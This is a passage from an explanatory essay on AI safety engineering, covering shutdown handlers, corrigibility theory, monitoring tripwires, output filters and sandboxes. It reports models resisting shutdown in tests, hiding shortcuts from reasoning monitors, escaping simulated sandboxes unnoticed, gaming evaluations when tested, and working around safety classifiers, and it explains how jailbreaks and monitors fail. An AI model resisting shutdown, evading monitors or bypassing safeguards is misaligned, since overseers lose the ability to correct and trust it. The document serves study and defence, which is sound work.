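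The tables have to cover every combination of conditions exactly once. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, give an example from a later version of the software, in which an operator uses two buttons to request or cancel a setting:

| "On" button | "Off" button | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
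| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

A requirement written in ordinary English could easily omit the last row.

The analysts worked almost entirely by hand. One file of 433 lines, only 34 of them executable, needed about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 thick binders. Kelly and many of his colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. He puts the cost at more than $18 million, or about $900 per line of code.

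Even so, the verification itself was cheap compared with the plant. Kelly estimates that interest on the construction debt was about $1.8 million a day, so the work cost about as much as ten days of interest. It also delayed the license, and Wassyng and colleagues call that delay extremely costly.

In 1990 the regulator accepted that the software was safe and gave the plant a conditional license. The license allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because checking a change might have required repeating the whole review. Ontario Hydro also had to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

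For the redesign, engineers put each part that was likely to change into its own module and checked the work in smaller steps. They also verified many constants as ranges, so someone could later adjust a value within its range without a new proof. The regulator checked the finished software by picking a slice that the developers couldn't predict and following it from start to finish. The FORTRAN system then had about 40,000 lines including comments, with 84 inputs and 27 outputs. The counts may have been made under different rules, but making the software easier to maintain evidently did not make it small.

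Kelly thinks the utility spent over $30 million without making the reactor any safer. He complains that the process did not cover the compiler, the timing or the computer's arithmetic, all of which belong to the trusted computing base. Wassyng and Lawford, who were consultants to the utility, consider the methods a success, especially in the redesign. Neither side reports how often the software failed before or after the review. Kelly's criticism of the gaps is fair, but he doesn't explain how else the regulator could have licensed finished software that lacked many of its design documents.

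### When stopping is dangerous

At Darlington, stopping the reactor leaves it in a safer state. A rocket in flight has no such state.

The first Ariane 5 took off on 4 June 1996 and flew normally for about 36 seconds. It carried two identical units that measured its position and movement, one active and one in reserve. Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a rule for stopping them:

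1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after takeoff, when it no longer served any purpose.
2. The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit number. Engineers had written it for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so the value was too large to fit.
3. The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The reserve unit did this first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second.
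4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow and began to break up, which set off its self-destruct system.

Both units ran the same software on the same data, so the shutdown rule shut both down. The rule would have been sensible if one unit had developed a random hardware fault, since the other could have taken over. Restarting the processors would not have helped, because a unit can't easily work out the rocket's orientation in mid-flight. The board concluded that the units should have kept supplying their best estimates, and it recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop doing so.

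The rule was about as simple as a rule can be, and it worked as specified. Its designers had assumed that a unit with an error was worse than no unit. But here the error was in a number that nobody needed, and the rest of the unit's output was still good.

A handler for an AI agent can do similar damage on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent is moving customer records between two databases, and the handler ends it after it has deleted a batch from the old database but before writing the batch to the new one. Operating systems can instead send a program a request to finish up and exit, but the program can ignore it. A common compromise is to send the request, wait ten seconds and then end the process by force. This protects the records if the agent is working properly, but it gives a misbehaving agent ten more seconds to act.

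### Why the handler's code is the easy part

An engineer can read the 40-line handler in a few minutes. Whether it works also depends on the agent, because an agent that plans ahead may treat the handler as an obstacle. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the problem: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Being unable to finish its task after a shutdown is enough to give the agent a reason to resist, even if it has no fear of death.

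*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, 2015) asks what goal would make an agent accept a shutdown button. The agent should do its normal work until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should neither cause nor prevent the press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

These conditions conflict. Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone stops it first. There is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the agent loses 1 point for the effort of disabling the button. The agent's expected score is 8 points if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it.

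The designers could offer the agent 15 points for shutting down when the button is pressed. The agent would then expect 11 points from leaving the button alone, but it could get 15 by arranging for someone to press it. If the designers instead offer exactly 10 points, the same as the agent gets when no one presses the button, it gains nothing by preventing a press or causing one.

Soares and colleagues studied this last approach, called utility indifference, and found that it gives an agent no reason to keep the button working, because the agent scores the same whether or not the button is pressed. An agent that finds the wire loose will not report it if doing so would lower its score by even a tenth of a point. It also has no reason to make its helpers obey the button. The 40-line handler had the same problem with an agent that started a second process. Soares and colleagues concluded that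 no proposal had met all their conditions.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) considered an agent that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its plan is worth 40 points to the person and a 30% chance that it would leave her 60 points worse off. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 points on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for her decision, and she knows whether the plan is good, she allows it only if it is good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 points on average, so the agent does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

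The advantage shrinks if the agent is surer of itself or the person makes mistakes:

| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Wait for a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 28 | 25.7 |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 37.6 |

In the last case, the agent does better by going ahead without her. An agent that is confident but mistaken would reason the same way, and that is the agent a person most needs to stop.

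A later result removes the assumption that the person can see everything the agent sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that an agent may do best to avoid the off switch even if it shares the person's goals perfectly and she is perfectly rational. For example, suppose an agent installs software updates. It knows how large an update is but not whether the server is busy, and the operator knows only whether the server is busy. The four cases are equally likely:

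| | Server quiet | Server busy |
|---|---|---|
| Small update | +40 | +10 |
| Large update | +40 | −60 |

If the agent always asks, the operator approves when the server is quiet and refuses when it is busy, because approving would then lose 25 points on average. This earns an average of 20 points. If the agent installs small updates without asking and asks only about large ones, the average rises to 22.5, so the operator is better off when the agent sometimes denies her the chance to stop it.

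In this example, the agent could solve the problem by telling her the size of the update. But Garber and colleagues show that in other cases, a limited ability to communicate can make the best agent defer less often, so good goals alone don't guarantee a working off switch. They don't conclude that agents should avoid shutdown, since a designer can't be sure that an agent shares anyone's goals.

### Tests of whether models allow a shutdown

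These theories describe agents that maximize a score, and language models may not behave that way. Several groups have therefore tested models directly.

In May 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When the instructions told the models to allow themselves to be shut down, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's codex-mini in 12, and o4-mini in one, while the Claude and Gemini models complied.

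Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade extended this work to 13 models and more than 100,000 runs in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). The highest rate of interference they recorded was 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on how clear and forceful the instruction was. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the instructions that normally has more authority.

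Researchers disagree about the cause. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had been given conflicting orders to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade suggested that training may reward models for getting around obstacles to a task. It also found that models interfered more when it emphasized in the instructions that they would never run again, which is some evidence for a tendency toward self-preservation, or at least for imitating one.

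The ambiguity explanation fits o3's fall from 79 runs to 7, but it fits less well for models that interfered in almost every run after an explicit instruction. All of these models are now old, so the rates are not estimates for current ones. Even so, the results undermine the assumption that a model will leave a shutdown handler alone because someone told it to.

The cause matters to a developer deciding how to train the next model, but an operator can act without knowing it. The model in these tests had access to the shutdown mechanism, so one remedy is to put the handler where the agent has no permission to change it.

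### A shutdown button that the AI wants to press

Conitzer proposes reversing the agent's incentive by making shutdown its main goal. The agent pursues its normal work as a secondary goal, and only because it can't reach the shutdown button.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an AI that escapes it finds a button that shuts it down. The designers make the outer one as strong and as slow to escape as they can. If the AI acquires a dangerous ability, it uses that ability to escape the inner sandbox, presses the button and shuts down. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens at a set pressure, with capability in place of pressure.

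The designers have to provide a separate shutdown trigger for each dangerous ability. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as the AI visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can have the AI shut down when it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the staff, so that an AI capable of manipulation would already have solved them.

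Conitzer gives an informal theorem that no one would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme. It needs four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

- Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop making stronger AIs.

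The proof takes one step. If somebody created a dangerous AI, a weaker one would already have pressed the button, and by the last assumption nobody would then have built the dangerous one.

The scheme needs the button to work, but none of the assumptions concerns the button's code. The inner sandbox is the difficult part, since its exits amount to a list of every ability that might be dangerous. Conitzer admits that the assumptions are strong. A developer whose AI keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. An AI whose training emphasized completing every objective might delay the shutdown until it had finished its other work. If an AI took several years to find the way out and people had come to depend on it, its sudden shutdown could cause serious harm.

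He suggests adding the button to other safety measures, a more modest claim than the theorem. Even an incomplete list of exits could help if the first dangerous ability to emerge is on it.

### Thresholds and missed events

The self-shutdown button is a tripwire that the AI aims to set off. An ordinary tripwire has to detect its signal without the AI's help. Most score each action by how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm above some threshold, so the designer has to trade off missed events against false alarms.

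Suppose an agent takes a million harmless actions a day and ten dangerous ones. A tripwire might perform like this:

| Threshold | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 7 of 10 | 1,000 |
| High | 5 of 10 | 100 |

The low threshold raises false alarms on only 1% of the harmless actions, but that is 10,000 false alarms a day. If every alarm stops the agent, it will never finish anything. If a person reviews each alarm for one minute, the false ones alone take 167 hours a day. An operator is therefore likely to choose a higher threshold and accept more misses, even if the comparison with the threshold is simple and correct.

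A second stage can ease this trade-off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found four incidents.

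Anthropic had already identified all four. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. A lower threshold would not have helped, because nobody had scanned those transcripts.

A missed event leaves no record, so operators can't count misses directly, but they can plant test events and see how many the tripwire catches. If it catches all of 100 planted events, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of events like those. The estimate doesn't apply to real events that differ from the planted ones, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't.

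### When the watched system recognizes the signal

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

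In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task measured agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other planted tests but did take them in an ordinary programming task. Peralice spent only a couple of days on this and calls the results very tentative.

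An operator who relied on the planted tests would underestimate how often the model takes shortcuts. A tripwire that passed those tests would also have been tested on few of the cases it was built to catch.

A model's belief that it is in a test can be wrong, too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its assigned task. When they recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. So an operator can't assume that a model will behave well whenever it doesn't suspect a test, or that its bad behavior is harmless whenever it does.

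UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. A monitor usually reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.
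- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models are better at leaving out a particular subject when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Undetected escapes.** In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was under 15%.

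The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan. But it has seen no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. According to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), some of the properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

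### Training that teaches a model to avoid the tripwire

A model can learn to avoid a tripwire without knowing that it exists. Training shifts the model toward outputs that earn more reward. If setting off a tripwire lowers the reward, the model can learn either to stop the bad behavior or to continue it without setting off the tripwire.

In October 2026 Google described a case in which this had happened by accident. Its developers penalize models for shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that in one training run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

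Suppose a tripwire reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions. Out of 1,000 shortcuts, it would miss 112 at the start of training and 364 at the end, because the model would mention fewer of them, even though the tripwire's code hadn't changed. A simpler tripwire that counted suspicious words would be even more misleading. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report as saying that words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent. An operator who looked only at the word count would have thought the problem was more than half solved, although features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common over the same period.

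The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to other tripwires, but it is hard to follow completely. If a tripwire detects a model misbehaving and the developers retrain the model until the alarms stop, they have trained it against the tripwire, even if no penalty used the signal directly. To check whether the behavior has stopped, they need a second tripwire that they did not use during the retraining.

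## Output filters

An output filter inspects the content of an answer, whereas a tripwire detects events. AI companies use output filters mostly to stop language models from helping people build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The filters also have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

### One answer, step by step

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage filter that Anthropic built for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix:

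1. The model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). To choose each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations.
2. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the answer is harmful. The system averages recent totals, so a single alarming word does not set it off.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the text goes to the user. For about 5.5% of traffic it doesn't, and the system passes the exchange to a classifier, a small language model that Anthropic trained to recognize harmful content. The classifier reads the question together with the answer so far.
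4. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the probe gives 2 because the answer names toxic gases, and the classifier gives −4 because this is ordinary safety advice. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. If the system blocks only scores above zero, the user gets the answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a cybersecurity filter with the same two stages. When it blocks an answer, a weaker model usually takes over. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it.

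A filter that scores an answer while the model is still writing can't take back words the user has already seen, so the output has to stop quickly once the filter flags it. This step can fail even if the classifier is right. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a program that offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat an earlier Anthropic filter. In one case that seemed to be a complete success, the classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

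### Word lists and learned classifiers

The simplest output filter is a word list, which blocks any answer that contains a listed word. If the list has 200 words of eight letters each, a program can search for all of them at once, storing only which word it has partly matched and how far. This takes at most 1,601 states, and the next byte can have 256 values, so there are about 410,000 cases. A computer can check them all in well under a second, and the result holds for answers of any length.

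A word list is a poor specification of what to block. A list that includes "poison" blocks advice for a parent whose child has swallowed poison, and it passes dangerous instructions that never use the word. Word lists work best when the hazard is a particular string, such as a password.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses a stricter version, in which the provider approves every possible question and answer in advance. The model then works like a large lookup table. Someone could in principle check every combination, but this might take an unreasonable amount of work, and the model would lose most of its usefulness.

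A learned classifier starts from a description of the hazard in ordinary language. Sharma and colleagues wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote questions and answers of both kinds, and other programs translated and rephrased them. The classifier learned from these examples, so it can judge wording that no one listed in advance.

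A classifier fits the hazard much better, but developers can no longer check it completely. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that even a small classifier with four billion parameters performs about eight billion operations for each token. Developers also have no exact specification to check its results against, because the constitution is written in English and the examples only illustrate it. They can measure error rates on samples, but they can't show that no errors remain.

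The linear probe is a middle case. On a mid-sized open model, it would need only about 377,000 operations per token, and an engineer could easily verify that it multiplies and adds correctly. But that check wouldn't establish that a high score means harm. The probe's roughly 188,000 weights would come from training, and its inputs come from inside the model it guards, so its trusted computing base includes the main system.

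### Why most blocked answers are harmless

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 100 million answers:

- 1,000 are harmful, of which the filter blocks 950 and passes 50.
- 99,999,000 are harmless, of which the filter blocks about 100,000.

Only 950 of roughly 100,950 blocked answers are harmful, or fewer than one in 100. In general, if r is the share of answers that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate,

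P(harmful, given blocked) = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

When harm is rare, the false alarm rate matters far more to this figure than the catch rate does:

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful share of blocked answers | Harmful answers passed, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 50 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 8.7% | 50 |
| 95% | 0.001% | 49% | 50 |

A person who asks this system 1,000 harmless questions a year can expect one false alarm. Closing an account over a single block would be unreasonable. A company can make each false alarm less disruptive by sending blocked questions to a weaker model.

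The 95% needs caution too, because it describes a typical mix of harmful requests, not an attacker who keeps rewording one until it passes.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior is acceptable. For example, someone could take a busy beaver machine that nobody knows will ever stop and add an instruction to delete the user's files when it does. The new program is harmful exactly if the machine stops. A perfect filter would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which no method can do.

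The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A deployed filter can block every program it can't classify, if its operators tolerate the false alarms.

Their second theorem covers answers of limited length as well. It assumes that:

- the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule that the user supplies
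- the user can reverse the rule to recover the original
- the filter sees only the rewritten answer and doesn't know the rule

If any acceptable text could be a forbidden text in another form, a filter that has to catch forbidden content in every form must either block everything or permit everything.

The third assumption fits older filters that read only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover filters that also read the question or the model's internal state, and Anthropic's newer filters read both. The first assumption holds only partly. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that made Claude Opus 4 disguise its answers. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. More capable models may lose less accuracy.

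Answers that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a filter stops a payroll assistant from revealing anyone's salary but permits averages. The average salary for a team of ten is $60,000, and the average without the manager is $58,000. The manager therefore earns $600,000 − $522,000 = $78,000, although neither answer alone reveals a salary. Glukhov and colleagues show that a filter that checks each answer separately cannot rule this out if it permits even two different answers.

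This result is the closest match to deployed filters, which mostly judge one conversation at a time. It assumes that the user knows how to get the parts and fit them together. An expert is more likely to know this than a beginner, and Sharma and colleagues designed their filter mainly to keep beginners from gaining expert abilities. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

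*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters with less computing power than the model. Its main theorem is about filters on prompts and uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver squares a number many times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to n.

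They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that accepts harmful requests hidden behind such puzzles. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not, so it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. The theorem has four main assumptions:

| Assumption | Does it hold for deployed filters? |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Probably, since cryptographers commonly assume it |
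| The filter runs much faster than the model | Yes, because a filter as expensive as the model would rarely be practical |
| The filter can't see inside the model | Yes for separate classifiers, no for probes |
| The model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys | No, as far as anyone knows |

Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but they argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and that some language models already behave differently during training than outside it. This is a fair reason not to promise that a filter is perfect, but it is weak evidence about how often filters on ordinary models fail.

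Another of their theorems covers output filters, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, though not enough to break cryptography. The harm in this case lies in consequences that neither the filter nor the model can check. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. By contrast, an expert can recognize instructions for a known weapon by reading them. The theorem therefore matters least for content of this kind, which today's filters mainly target.

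### Measured performance

In 2025 tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with their filter and 14% without it. The filter increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it alone got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

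| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

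The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The previous generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, while the newest design adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but in their own table the previous generation's rate is only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the newest one.

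The bypass rates come from very few events. Attackers found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system and one in 198,000 on the newest. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favorable to the newer one would happen about 15% of the time. The tests also used different questions and rewards for some of the designs. Nobody in the paid program found an attack on the two-classifier system that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

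Combining a probe with a classifier seems to help for the same reason that combining diverse programs can. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The combination stopped more attacks than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mix of scores using the test data, which biases the result upward, but an equal mix did nearly as well.

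### A broad filter with a weaker model behind it

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters, which covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being blocked, a session of 50 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one block.

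A fallback of this kind reduces what the filter has to get right. If the filter blocks a request, the user gets at most what the older model can and will provide. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because its filters send the test questions to Opus 4.8. The fallback does not protect against requests that the filters miss.

Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this safety margin means a minor bypass usually exposes only low-risk behavior. Amazon researchers found such a bypass within days of the launch, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything the bypass had revealed. It still trained a new classifier,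 which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming.

The margin caused problems for some users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. If the testers counted every blocked answer as wrong, the filters blocked about 40% of these harmless questions. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and an average over all users can hide the fact that a filter makes the model nearly useless to chemists.

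Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5's answers to requests about developing advanced AI models less effective without telling the user (Willison, 2026). It dropped the secrecy after an outcry, apologized, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Secret filtering hides false positives, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter or the model caused it, and so can't report the error.

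In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In both cases the developers changed the specification as well as the classifier. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only the compiled version. The form of the code is a proxy for the user's intentions, so the rule will sometimes block a defender.

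Fable 5.1's filters caught essentially all the harmful requests in Anthropic's own cybersecurity test. A test that a filter passes completely can't be used to measure further improvement. Anthropic still describes a jailbreak as extremely difficult but not impossible.

Models can also get around filters. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. Together with cases in which the model started helper agents without permission checks, these made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean up to 100 in every million.

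## Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever the program is trying to do. Unlike an output filter, it doesn't have to judge what an answer means. The strength of this limit depends largely on how much the program still shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

### What a program shares with its host

A program normally can't access a disk or a network card directly. It has to go through the operating system's kernel by making system calls, and Linux has more than 300 of these. A process sandbox runs the program on the host's kernel but restricts which calls it can make and which files it can open. A container also gives the program its own set of files, processes and network connections, but the host's kernel still handles every call. Docker, a popular container system, blocks only about 44 system calls by default, because ordinary software needs most of the others.

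A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel, which handles the program's system calls. A hypervisor beneath the guest kernel allocates the real hardware. It intervenes only for several dozen kinds of event and for requests to virtual devices, such as a simulated disk.

| | Shared with the host | Interface | Trusted computing base, besides hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, processor, permitted files | System calls that the rules allow | Host kernel and the rules |
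| Container | Kernel, processor | System calls, minus a few | Host kernel, container software and its settings |
| Virtual machine | Processor, memory chips, devices | Virtual devices and several dozen events | Hypervisor, virtual devices and usually the host kernel |
| Separate computer | Building, power and any cables | Network connection or a disk that someone carries | Equipment at the other end and the people with access |

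Most hypervisors depend on the host's kernel, so it usually stays in the trusted computing base. But a program inside the virtual machine can't call the host's kernel directly, which matters when the kernel has a fault. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux fault that let programs gain privileges they should not have had and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. A fault like this can expose the host to a program in a container, whereas an attacker who exploits it in a virtual machine's guest kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

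A few entry points can still lead to a lot of code. In 2015 a security company found a serious fault in QEMU, a program that supplies virtual devices to many hypervisors. The fault was about 11 years old and was in the virtual floppy disk drive, which hardly anyone needed.

### One file request

Suppose an agent asks to read `/work/report.csv`. In a container, the request goes like this:

1. The agent's program makes a system call, and the processor switches to the host's kernel.
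2. A filter checks which call it is. The filter could refuse every request to open a file, but it can't judge this one, because it receives the memory address of the file's name and not the name.
3. The kernel looks up the name in the container's view of the files, follows any links and checks permissions.
4. The kernel's file system and disk driver fetch the data and copy it to the program.

The host's kernel does all the work after step 1, with the same code that serves every other program on the machine.

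In a virtual machine with its own virtual disk, the hypervisor never receives the file's name:

1. The program makes the same system call, and the guest kernel looks up the name and checks permissions.
2. If the data is already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel returns it, and the host plays no part.
3. Otherwise the guest kernel asks the virtual disk for, say, eight blocks starting at block 51,200.
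4. The hypervisor checks that those blocks lie within the virtual disk, reads them from the host and puts them in the guest's memory.

Checking a range of block numbers is much simpler than interpreting a path with links and permissions. If the guest kernel misinterprets the path, the program may get the wrong file from the virtual disk, but not a file from the host.

That advantage shrinks once the user wants the agent to work on real files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. The user gives the virtual machine access to a folder on the host, so software on the host has to handle names and links again. Anthropic warns that this software must work out where a link leads before checking whether the path is allowed, because a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it.

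### Exits that the isolation code does not control

Anthropic's other two agent products isolate the agent differently. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in containers that last for one session and have no access to the user's computer. The containers use gVisor, which handles most system calls itself and passes a smaller set to the host's kernel. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine in a process sandbox that allows reading, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. The server container is the safest of the three for the user, but the least useful because it can't work on the user's files.

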